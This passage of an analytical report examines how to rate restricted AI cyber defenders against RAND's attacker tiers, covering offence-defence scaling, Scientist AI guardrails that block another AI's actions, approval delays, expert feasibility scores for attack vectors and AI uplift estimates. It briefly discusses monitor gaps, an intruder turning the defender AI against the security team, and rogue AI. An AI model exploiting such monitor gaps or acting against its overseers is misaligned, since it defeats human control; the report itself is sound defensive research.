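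Zhang's scheme does not capture the effect of the bribe. He counts inside access as a form of infrastructure, in the second of four tiers, below equipment that the attackers own. The criminals already have a 3 for infrastructure, so their score stays the same when they gain an employee's password. The password makes the attack far more dangerous for most companies, but a defender who had only the six scores would not know the criminals had it.

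### Is a single scale good enough?

RAND responds to objections like these by arguing that comparison requires simplification, and that readers can adjust for attackers who do not fit. This is a good argument, because the six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, many of which probably describe no real attacker, and a company could test its defences against only a few of them.

The combinations also have no single order. On RAND's scale, a company that can stop OC3 can normally expect to stop OC1 and OC2 too. Zhang's other worked example, a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone, has more knowledge and patience than the five criminals but fewer people and much less money. Neither attacker ranks above the other, so stopping one is little evidence that a company can stop the other. The difference between them supports the case for detailed profiles, but the lack of a single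 order makes it impossible to say how high up the scale a defence goes.

Detailed scores are only useful if people assign them consistently, and Zhang's examples raise doubts about that. He describes the student as having little experience with AI beyond ordinary chatbots, but gives the student a 2 for technical sophistication, the tier for people who run their own models. The criminals have "intermediate" skill with AI but get a 3, the tier he calls "advanced". They also get a 3 for infrastructure, which requires attackers to own and control their equipment, but they rent theirs. Three of the twelve scores look one tier too high, and other people using the scheme would probably disagree more often. On RAND's scale, a mistake of one tier in one attribute would rarely change an operation's level.

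There is also some evidence that a common scale helps companies explain themselves. In a policy passage quoted by Zhang, Google DeepMind argues that the people whom AI would help most with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to be as capable of stealing the model as "RAND OC3 groups". Readers can look up OC3 and dispute the claim, which would be much harder if the policy used a phrase such as "sophisticated criminals" instead.

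RAND's level is probably the better choice for rating an AI defender, with a note on whichever attacker attributes matter to that defender. A monitoring system that needs ten days of records to recognise unusual behaviour might catch a criminal group that stays for four months and miss one that finishes in six days. Both operations could be OC3, so the system's rating would have to specify how long the attackers stay.

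## Arguments about whether a restricted AI can hold off stronger attackers

Defenders have some advantages that don't depend on skill, as a bank vault does against burglars. An AI defender therefore doesn't necessarily have to be as skilled as the people and tools attacking it, and deliberately limiting it doesn't necessarily limit its rating. The disagreement is about how many of those advantages remain when the attacker is strong and the defender has to ask permission before it acts.

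### What a defender has that its attacker lacks

A company defending its own systems has the source code of its software, a list of its machines, and records of who usually logs in and when. An outsider has to work all this out and risks getting caught with each wrong guess. This argument depends on the attacker starting outside. That is true of OC1, OC2 and the criminal syndicates in OC3, but not of OC3 insiders, who may know the systems better than the security staff do, or of OC5 operations, which can draw on access that a state has built up over decades.

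A software maker can also fix a flaw once for all its customers, which protects them even from a state that found the same flaw years ago and saved it for later. This works only if the flaw is in the software and customers install the fix. It therefore helps least against states that can tamper with products during manufacture, because a software fix doesn't repair an altered chip. Customers who are slow to install the fix may be worse off for a while, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was, and even an OC1 amateur with a rented AI model might be able to do that.

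Defenders may get new AI models first if the developer runs an early-access programme. A few weeks' lead could let them find and fix many flaws before criminals have the same model. The lead helps most against OC1 to OC3 attackers who depend on models anyone can rent. A leading state might build its own model or steal the weights, which would leave the defender with no lead.

Finally, defenders can use several layers. Suppose an intruder has to get past three layers, each of which stops 70% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, only $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of attempts succeed. But if the same AI model runs all three and has the same weakness in each, an attacker who finds it gets through everything, and as many as 30% of attempts could succeed. Layers therefore help a weak defender most when they differ from each other. OC4 and OC5 attackers have the time and staff to look for a weakness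 that the layers share.

### What happens when both sides get better

AI will probably improve attackers and defenders together, so it matters which side gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. One of their models covers the search for unknown software flaws. A system has $N$ flaws, the attacker puts in enough effort to find $A$ of them, and the defender enough to find $D$. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is

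$$E[S]=\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. The table shows the result for ten flaws, the number Garfinkel and Dafoe use in their graphs.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days for an attacker who makes the same effort | Zero-days for an attacker who finds all ten | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero-day |
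|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

When an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching for flaws, more effort helps the attacker until each side finds half of them, and helps the defender after that. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, but with enough searching the defender finds nearly all of them and leaves the attacker little to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

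The third column gives the best argument for a restricted defender. Once an attacker can find all ten flaws, more skill doesn't help, so the outcome depends only on how many the defender missed. A defender that finds all ten is safe from zero-days whatever the attacker's level.

However, the same column shows how hard this is. One zero-day may be enough to get in. In a system with 1,000 flaws, a defender that found 99% of them would still leave ten for a thorough attacker. Even a modest restriction could therefore weaken the defense considerably. If refusals reduced the share found to 95%, fifty flaws would remain.

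The model also makes some assumptions that favour the defender. It treats a flaw as fixed as soon as the defender finds it, which leaves out delays such as a month's wait for approval of the repair. It also includes no new flaws during the period, although programmers add them constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the long run would decisively favour defence if automated tools found large majorities of the flaws faster than new ones appeared, but they considered the tools' short-run effect ambiguous.

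Garfinkel and Dafoe also discuss a much more pessimistic view from the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders. If so, fixing a flaw rarely takes anything away from an attacker. The most sophisticated study of rediscovery that they knew of supported him, though not conclusively. In their model, Rescorla's conclusion holds when both sides search a little, but not when the defender searches almost everywhere.

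Another of the model's simplifications matters more for restricted AI. It treats the flaws each side finds as unrelated, but similar AI tools might find similar ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that overlap favours the defender. In the extreme case, everyone finds the easiest flaws first. If both sides find the easiest five of ten, the attacker gets no zero-days, compared with 2.5 in the table. But if the attacker has a better AI and finds eight, it gets the three that the defender's AI was too weak to find. Parity therefore matters a great deal in this case, because even a slightly weaker defender leaves flaws that the attacker can find.

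### Why detection gets harder with volume

Flaws are only one way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce their pattern:

- Full coverage of any one route reduces the attacker's success there to about zero.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
- With less investment, some routes have gaps that the attacker can use.
- The whole attack fails if it fails on every route, and a gap on one route is enough for some success.

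A company can fairly easily meet the first condition for a software flaw by fixing it. It would struggle to meet the second for all 38 of RAND's attack vectors, because some, such as bribing an employee, can't be fixed with a software patch. France likewise failed to cover every route in 1940, when the German army invaded across the Belgian border, which the fortified Maginot Line did not protect.

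Missile defence is a better comparison for an AI that watches for intruders. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target, so doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through. Intrusions may work the same way. If an AI monitor catches 90% of attempts, 10 succeed when there are 100 attempts and 100 succeed when there are 1,000. Catching one intruder may do little to stop the next, unlike a patch, which closes a flaw to all later attackers.

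The offence-defence argument for restricted AI is therefore strongest against attackers up to OC3 who exploit software flaws, provided the defender finds nearly all the flaws those attackers can find. It can hold for part of an OC4 operation, because patching a flaw also makes it useless to a state that has been saving it for later. It fails at OC5, where attackers may know about whole classes of unpublished flaws and can switch to spies or altered hardware if the software is secure.

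### An AI that understands attacks but doesn't act

Developers can restrict an AI without limiting its knowledge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list several ways to make an AI safer: narrow its knowledge to one field, reduce the actions it can take, let it plan only a short way ahead, or have another AI check what it does. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, would keep broad intelligence but remove the goals and the means of acting. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

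One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation, and the system would block the action if that probability were above a set limit. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, and the surrounding software compares the predicted benefits, harms and uncertainty with preset limits before allowing it. A check like this could replace some human approvals and would presumably be much faster.

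If the proposal works, a defender could know as much about hacking as its attacker and still be unable to hack anyone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guardrails of this kind, which shows that the idea has some support but not that it works. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees, which makes it unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system.

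A simpler problem with using a guardrail against outsiders is that it only checks actions that somebody submits to it, and an intruder with a stolen password doesn't submit anything. The guardrail could still block harmful actions that an intruder tricked the company's own AI agents into attempting. To catch the intruder directly, other software would have to collect the login records and ask the Scientist AI whether they look like a break-in. That software would also have to keep a record of past activity, because Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. Without that record, the system could miss an attacker who did one slightly odd thing a week for six months.

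The safety guarantees also concern whether the AI itself is dangerous, not whether it can stop attackers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a system that would be dangerous even behind its guardrail. The proof doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse the system. The result is useful to an owner worried that the defender might turn on them. But a missed intrusion is usually an honest mistake, so the proof doesn't provide the probability that a rating needs.

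Two of the other limits matter most against strong attackers. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper requires that nobody has selected the training data with hostile intent, but a state might well try to do so. The system also aims for the best prediction its data supports, and that prediction can be wrong about a method nobody has published. A Scientist AI asked in 1980 about an unpublished code-breaking technique might honestly have called it unlikely. The 2025 design could even refuse the question, since it lets the guardrail reject extremely improbable scenarios or pass them to a human. The claim that somebody had replaced a metal bar inside a typewriter would probably have seemed that improbable.

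The argument for Scientist AI is therefore most convincing up to OC3, where the attacks mostly resemble earlier ones. At OC4 it depends on good records and clean data, and at OC5 both are doubtful. Bengio and colleagues concede that defending humanity against a rogue AI system may require a safe superintelligent agent, which, unlike Scientist AI, could act. Such a threat is beyond RAND's scale, which covers human institutions.

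### The case that restrictions favour the attacker

Steven Byrnes's 2022 essay on defending the world against out-of-control AGIs (AI systems with broad, human-level ability) is pessimistic. Other pessimistic arguments also apply to ordinary attackers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI, unlike a hostile one, has to obey the law, and adds that an attacker who wins decisively in one area can bring down the whole defence. It still favours many imperfect layers of defence, and concludes that the balance between offence and defence is uncertain.

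The legal point applies at every level, since amateurs and criminals also break the law. Obeying the law hinders a company fairly little when it is protecting one asset, because it can legally lock its own accounts and repair its own software. It hinders the company more when it wants to break into the attacker's server to see what was taken. At OC4 and above, the attackers also have a state's legal protection, so calling the police may not help either.

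The warning about one decisive loss depends on what the defender has to protect. An AI that guards the whole world must not fail even once, while a company's rating covers one asset for one period and allows for some failures. Model weights are an awkward case because a single theft is permanent. Each new attacker would also add to the chance that one gets through. *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, a discussion of the world after researchers have made AI obedient, includes the worry that more and more self-improving AIs will appear unless somebody stops their spread.

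In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) makes a more hopeful assumption for the sake of argument. He supposes that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to gain long-term influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that would gain about as much. The name comes from board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a sure way to win such a game, because the first player could adopt it. Christiano accepts that the assumption can fail, for instance if people hand their resources to an AI that turns out to have bad goals.

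A restricted defender has trouble with both main conditions. The first is that the two sides must be similar in size. A large company meets this condition against OC1 or OC2 attackers. It might match the staff and budget of an OC4 operation, but it is unlikely to match those of an OC5 operation. The second condition is that the humans' AI must be good enough. Christiano explained that the AI he had in mind would learn from a smarter one that knew everything the hostile AIs knew about which resources are useful. Removing the defender's knowledge of hacking would break that condition, but limiting its permissions would not.

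In the same discussion, the commenter Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a complicated strategy well enough to use it. This may be the real disagreement. Christiano replied that the AI should do what the user would want after reflection, such as gaining influence while the user stays in control. Wei Dai complained that Christiano was using a narrow meaning of the user's wishes to argue that the AI was safe and a broad one to argue that it could compete.

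The same problem affects a security manager who has to approve an AI's actions. Approving whatever the AI recommends does little to restrict it, but if she approves only what she understands, the defence is limited by her understanding as well as the model's. This hardly matters against OC1 or OC2 attackers, because she will probably recognise the attack. Against an OC5 method that nobody outside a spy agency has seen, she may refuse the only action that would have worked.

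The strategy-stealing assumption also requires the defender to have time to respond, and an attacker who copies the weights in one attempt gives the defender none. The assumption may be reasonable for a long competition between many groups, but it is weak support for rating the defence of a single file.

### Which restriction affects which job

The five kinds of restriction described earlier affect different work, but much of this argument treats them as one. The ratings in the table are judgements of how badly each kind impairs five defensive jobs, based on what each job requires. Only tests can show how large the effects are.

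| Restriction | Finding flaws | Patching | Detecting | Responding | Investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skills | Badly: it overlooks flaws it can't understand | Partly: it can install fixes but not write difficult ones | Partly: it misses unfamiliar methods | Little | Badly: it can't take custom malware apart |
| Refusals | Badly, if it won't show that a flaw is usable | Partly, if it won't attack a fix to test it | Little | Little | Partly, if it won't analyse malware |
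| Limited permissions | Badly, if it can't read the code | Badly, if it can't change software | Badly, if it can't read the records | Badly, if it can't lock accounts or disconnect machines | Partly: missing records leave gaps |
| Required human approval | Little | Partly: each fix has to wait | Little | Badly in a fast attack | Little |
| Access limited to vetted users | Badly for companies outside the programme | Partly for companies outside it | Little | Little | Partly for companies outside it |

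Missing skills and refusals most weaken a restricted AI's ability to find flaws and investigate, tasks that require the same knowledge an attacker needs. They should matter less at OC1 and OC2, where most attacks use known flaws and quick patching stops many of them, than at OC3 and above, where attackers have the resources for zero-days and custom malware.

Limited permissions can ruin a defence at any level. A highly capable model that can't read the login records won't detect an amateur with a stolen password. But permissions also limit the damage if an intruder takes control of the defender. If the AI can lock every account, the intruder could use it to lock out the security team during an attack. It would make sense to grant read access broadly, except to the most sensitive files, and to be more careful with permission to change things.

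### Ten hours or several months

Human approval mainly adds delay, so its effect depends on how fast the attacker is. In an example with invented figures, an attacker needs 10 hours to break in and copy a company's model weights. The AI defender detects the attack after 4 hours, and disconnecting the affected machines takes almost no time. If the defender can do this automatically, it stops the attack with 6 hours to spare. If it has to wait 8 hours for a manager to wake up and approve, it disconnects the machines at hour 12, 2 hours after the attacker has finished.

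Containment works only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{wait}}<t_{\text{attack}}$$

The company could fix the problem by cutting the wait for approval to less than 6 hours, or by detecting the attack within 2 hours. A more skilled defender might detect it that early without any change to the approval rule. But if better AI tools let the attacker finish in 3 hours, even automatic containment fails, because the defender doesn't notice the attack until hour 4.

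Now suppose that the attacker stays for 90 days and copies the weights only at the end. An 8-hour wait is a third of a day, so it hardly matters. What matters is whether the defender notices anything. If it has a 1% chance of detecting the intruder each day, and the days are independent, the chance that it does so within 90 days is

$$1-0.99^{90}\approx 0.60$$

Removing the 8-hour wait would raise the overall chance of detection by only about 0.1 percentage points. Raising the daily chance from 1% to 3% would raise the overall chance to about 94%. If the attacker were careful enough to cut the daily chance to 0.1%, the overall chance would fall to about 9%. The real overall chance might be lower than the 1% daily rate implies, because an intruder who has escaped notice for two months is probably good at hiding, which would put the chance of detection on each later day below 1%.

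Patient attackers also have to hurry at some point. If the 90-day intruder spends the last 5 hours copying files, and the defender notices only the copying, the 8-hour wait is again too long. A company could therefore let the AI disconnect a single machine or pause a large file transfer on its own, and require approval for anything bigger. That would stop the copying in this example, but an attacker could cause repeated false alarms until annoyed staff switched the automatic response off.

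## Expert estimates of what each tier can do

Most of the probabilities in the arguments above are made-up examples. To find more realistic ones, RAND asked experts how likely an operation at each OC level is to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors. The answers help show which attacks a rating has to cover, but they are opinions, and they are least reliable for the strongest attackers.

### How RAND produced the scores

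RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at companies that build the most advanced AI models, and four more had done so in the past. The rest were six government national security staff, six security specialists from industry, and two experts on insider threats. The government staff are the most likely to have seen a state operation from the inside, so the scores for OC4 and OC5 may depend on a few people.

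RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. It also accepted vectors that most commenting experts considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said attackers had used in secret. It then collected scores from 1 to 5, asked the experts to correct its draft, and held workshops where they could argue in person.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. If nobody challenged a score, everyone may have agreed with it, or few people may have known enough to object. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average.

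RAND also discarded claims that existing evidence contradicted, such as that a group can't carry out an attack it has already carried out several times. These corrections mostly raise scores, because a few known cases are enough to prove that an attack is possible, while a lack of known cases doesn't prove that it is impossible.

Each score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company at SL1, which has only the protections available everywhere. If an attack is meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had it. An attack counts as a success if it gets the attackers closer to the weights, even if they need several more steps to copy them.

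The score also depends on whether the attackers would accept the cost and risk, so a low score can mean that they are unable or unwilling to act. Armed break-ins, for example, score 2 at OC4, although a state with 100 people and $10 million could presumably find armed men. If a model became valuable enough, that score could rise without any change in the state's abilities.

### What the scores show

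The table has nine of the 38 rows in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Attacking software that lacks an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
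| Using a mistake in the security settings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | SL1 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Side-channel attack, such as reading signals that equipment leaks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

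The last column applies RAND's rule that a defence against a vector belongs in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. For example, lone professionals score 2 for finding a zero-day, so protection against zero-days should start at SL2. RAND started from this rule and then adjusted its lists of defences with the experts, partly because some measures depend on others.

Counting all 38 rows shows how the threat grows from level to level.

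| Level | Vectors that score above 1 | Vectors that score 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 38 | 29 |

The biggest jump is from OC2 to OC3, where fourteen vectors become feasible. That is partly because the OC3 column combines syndicates with insiders.

RAND counts eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for states. Nine rows fit that description, but RAND probably left out military takeover, which scores above 1 only at OC5. Seven of the nine involve buildings, hardware or people. An AI defender that reads code and login records would miss most of these, however skilled it was. It could still work against a state's digital attacks, which also get more likely, but it would cover a smaller share of the vectors.

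The row for mistakes in security settings is the most encouraging for a restricted defender. Even an OC5 operation scores only 3 there, presumably because it can only exploit mistakes that exist. Checking settings requires little knowledge of how to attack, so a restricted AI could do it well and make this route harder for every tier.

A company can't use the scores to judge how well its defences work, because they describe a company with very little protection. RAND didn't publish a second set for companies at SL3 or SL4. A planner can use the scores to list the attacks that a rating must cover, but needs other evidence that the defence stops those attacks.

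### Why a score of 1 is not zero

RAND calls a vector with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", but the score includes anything up to a 20% chance. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding each time, and twenty independent operations try it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

With five operations the chance is about 23%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. To keep the overall risk from twenty operations to 5%, the company would have to cut the chance per operation to about 0.26%. RAND's rule for choosing defences uses the score for one attempt, so a frequently attacked company that follows it could leave out a defence it needs.

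The 64% figure may also be too high for a particular company, because RAND's scores average over targets as well as attackers. A 5% average could mean, at one extreme, that each attempt has a 5% chance of success at every company or, at the other, that every attempt succeeds at one company in twenty and fails at the rest. In the second case, twenty attempts on a randomly chosen company still have only a 5% chance of success, because the later attempts have the same result as the first.

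Most real cases probably fall between 5% and 64%. A company can narrow the range by finding out whether it has the weakness, and an AI defender with permission to inspect its systems could help.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords or using flaws in software. They gave very different answers about wiretaps, physical access, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or planting people. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and access to many zero-days at once. Most agreed that nobody really knew how feasible attacks on the AI systems themselves were.

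The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. RAND's table doesn't show this, because it gives only one number per entry. A 3 for side-channel attacks at OC5 could mean that most experts said 3, or that half said 1 and half said 5. A company should plan differently in the two cases, since the second leaves a real possibility that the attack nearly always works.

The experts disagreed most about OC4 attackers, and this uncertainty directly affects the security levels. Of the eight vectors that first become feasible at OC4, five score exactly 2 there, one point above the cut-off. If the experts had been slightly more sceptical about those five, the rule would have moved the defences against them from SL4 to SL5.

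The estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. RAND also notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. An estimate based only on discovered operations would therefore understate how capable and active the top tiers are.

### Attacks through people

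The experts agreed on few subjects outside ordinary hacking, but they did agree that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND's next study supports this view. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors for stealing the know-how behind AI models, and the people they consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5.

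The apparent conflict with the 2024 scores, which give bribery and extortion a 1 at both OC1 and OC2, probably comes from a difference in the asset. An amateur is unlikely to bribe an engineer into copying terabytes of weights, but could overhear a useful idea at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues particularly mention employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation or in a talk. Exploiting such slips takes little skill, so even a rating against amateurs has to cover conversations when the asset is know-how.

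### How much AI helps each tier

RAND's scores date from 2024 and don't separate attackers who use AI from those who don't. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the difference. They modelled nine attacks, from an OC1 amateur who redirects invoice payments to an OC5 team that steals missile designs. In each model, the expected yearly damage is

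$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}$$

Murray and colleagues split each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They assumed that the attacker must complete every step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each one. They first estimated a baseline without useful AI, using crime reports, case studies and a review by a security expert. They then asked how each number would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

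Murray and colleagues' most detailed example is a ransomware attack by an OC3 group on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a flaw in a public web application, steals data, encrypts the firm's files and demands payment. They put the baseline chance of initial access at 60%. This is close to RAND's score of 4, or 60–80%, for OC3 attackers who target unpatched software, although RAND's average technology company may have been better protected than this firm.

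Getting in is only the start. The group then has a 50% chance of running its malicious code, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of moving to other machines, and 80% of encrypting the data. Each figure assumes that the previous step worked, so the chance of completing all five is

$$0.60\times0.50\times0.70\times0.65\times0.80\approx 0.11$$

Any other steps in the model would lower this a little further. About 30% of victims then pay.

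Some of the experts thought that a very capable AI could bring the chance of initial access close to 100%. If nothing else changed, the chance of completing all five steps would rise only from 11% to 18%. Suppose the firm also had a restricted AI defender that only watched for movement between machines, and that it cut the chance of that step succeeding from 65% to 10%. The group would then complete all five steps less than 3% of the time, even if it always got in. A defender that is good at stopping one necessary step can therefore make up for being useless against another. This works only if the attackers can't avoid that step, and a group that found everything it wanted on the first machine wouldn't need to move.

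### Who made the estimates

Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The human experts covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against a small firm, because that one attack required 50 such estimates from each person.

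For the other eight, Murray and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to answer as five different kinds of expert. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware attack, where a comparison was possible, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's.

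The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers much worse at their work. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With only nine people, one odd answer can noticeably change the result.

With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models. It rose most for the OC1 amateur, mainly because AI helps write personalised emails and research victims. Expected damage fell for OC5 espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues think that part of the fall came from the way the AI reported its uncertainty.

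They also modelled an AI that could solve every task in both tests, and total risk was significantly higher again. That AI may be closer to what attackers can use now, since the October 2025 figures are based on an AI that solved 55% of the tasks it attempted in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench.

Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible because an AI model produced most of them. They also did not account for improvements in defences. The results are therefore more useful as evidence that AI can raise the risk from several tiers than for predicting how a company with its own AI defender would fare.

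### Placing an attacker who uses AI

Murray and colleagues keep each attacker at its original level even when it gains access to AI. An OC1 amateur who gets a good AI model is still OC1, but is more likely to succeed. RAND's definitions can support a different classification, because they include any operation roughly comparable to the team they describe. An amateur with an AI model might be comparable to a much stronger team.

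A tier system can place attackers either by what they put in (people, money and time) or by what they can achieve. In the invented example below, a company faces nineteen amateur (OC1) operations and one OC3 operation a year. Its defences let through 0.1% of amateur operations and 5% of OC3 operations. A new AI model then makes each amateur as dangerous as the OC3 group.

| | Before the new AI | After, placed by inputs | After, placed by achievement |
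|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 operations | 19, each with a 0.1% chance | 19, each with a 5% chance | None |
| OC3 operations | 1, with a 5% chance | 1, with a 5% chance | 20, each with a 5% chance |
| Chance of at least one success | About 7% | About 64% | About 64% |

The danger is the same either way, but which part of the company's rating becomes wrong depends on how it assigns attackers to tiers. If it assigns them by inputs, its OC1 rating is out of date and it has to test its defences against amateurs again. If it assigns them by achievement, its claim to stop 95% of OC3 operations is still true, but there are now more of them, and a customer who saw only the 95% figure would not know that the yearly risk had grown ninefold.

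Ratings last longer if attackers are placed in tiers by what they achieve. A defence that can stop an OC3 operation can stop it whether ten criminals or one amateur with an AI model is behind it. But AI doesn't improve every skill equally. It might raise an amateur's score for finding a zero-day from 1 to 4, the same as a syndicate's, while leaving their score for bribery at 1.

In the ransomware workshop, some experts argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, which rented its ransomware to other criminals, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. An amateur who matches a syndicate on a few rows of RAND's table isn't fully an OC3 attacker, and a company that prepared for an OC3 attacker might spend money on the wrong defences.

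What an attacker achieves also depends on the target. An amateur whose AI tool breaks into a neglected system might fail against a well-maintained one, so the same amateur would be at different levels for different companies. An attacker's people, money and time don't vary with the target in this way, and a planner can estimate them before an attack.

It is hard to decide how to count AI among an attacker's inputs. A model that anyone can rent for $50 is easy to treat as part of the budget, but one that a state has trained or stolen is more like the hacking tools and servers that RAND counts as infrastructure, and it could justify a higher level. Two amateurs with $800 each might belong in different tiers because one of them has a model that nobody else can get.

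Inputs are still the better basis for rating a defence, if the rating names the AI tools the attacker may use. The planner can then keep RAND's levels and update the scores one row at a time. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks on AI systems, but not finding a zero-day. Since AI models can now find some software flaws themselves, that row probably needs a new score first, especially for OC1, where the 2024 estimate was no more than 20%.

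## Audits and certification against a stated attacker

RAND's experts scored an average company, whereas testing laboratories have rated particular products against stated attackers since the 1990s. The laboratories' methods work best on products that don't change much, such as the chip in a bank card.

### Adding up the effort of an attack

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. A laboratory looks for ways to break the product and gives each one points for the effort it takes. The total is the "attack potential" that an attacker would need. The general method, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), uses five factors:

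- Elapsed time: how long it takes to find the flaw and build the attack.
- Expertise: general skill, from a layman to several experts in different fields.
- Knowledge of the target: from public information to secrets that only a few of the developer's staff know.
- Opportunity: how much access to the product the attack requires.
- Equipment: from free downloads to specially built machines.

The point values are a convention. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows them to be adjusted for other technologies. Smartcards have their own table, in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency. This table replaces the opportunity factor with the number of cards the attackers need, and adds a factor for special test cards. It also counts the effort twice, first for whoever works out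 the attack and then for someone else who repeats it on another card from written instructions.

In the example below, the attack is invented but the points are ENISA's.

| Factor | Working out the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 | Five hours | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | A manual that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | Public, since the instructions cover it | 0 |
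| Cards needed | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special test cards | Not required | 0 | Not allowed | – |
| Total | | 14 | | 9 |

The two totals add up to 23. On ENISA's scale, a total of 0–15 earns no rating. Higher totals mean the card resists attackers with Basic (16–20), Enhanced-Basic (21–24), Moderate (25–30) or High (31 or more) potential. If this is the easiest attack that works, the card is rated Enhanced-Basic. A bank that wanted protection from attackers with High potential would need a different card.

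### When the grade changes and the card doesn't

Suppose an AI tool lets a proficient attacker develop the same attack in four days. The score for time falls from 3 points to 2 and the score for expertise from 5 to 2, so the total drops to 19 and the card rates only Basic. In principle the method can account for AI, because attacks that take less time and expertise get fewer points. But someone has to redo the calculation, and a certificate from last year would still show the old grade.

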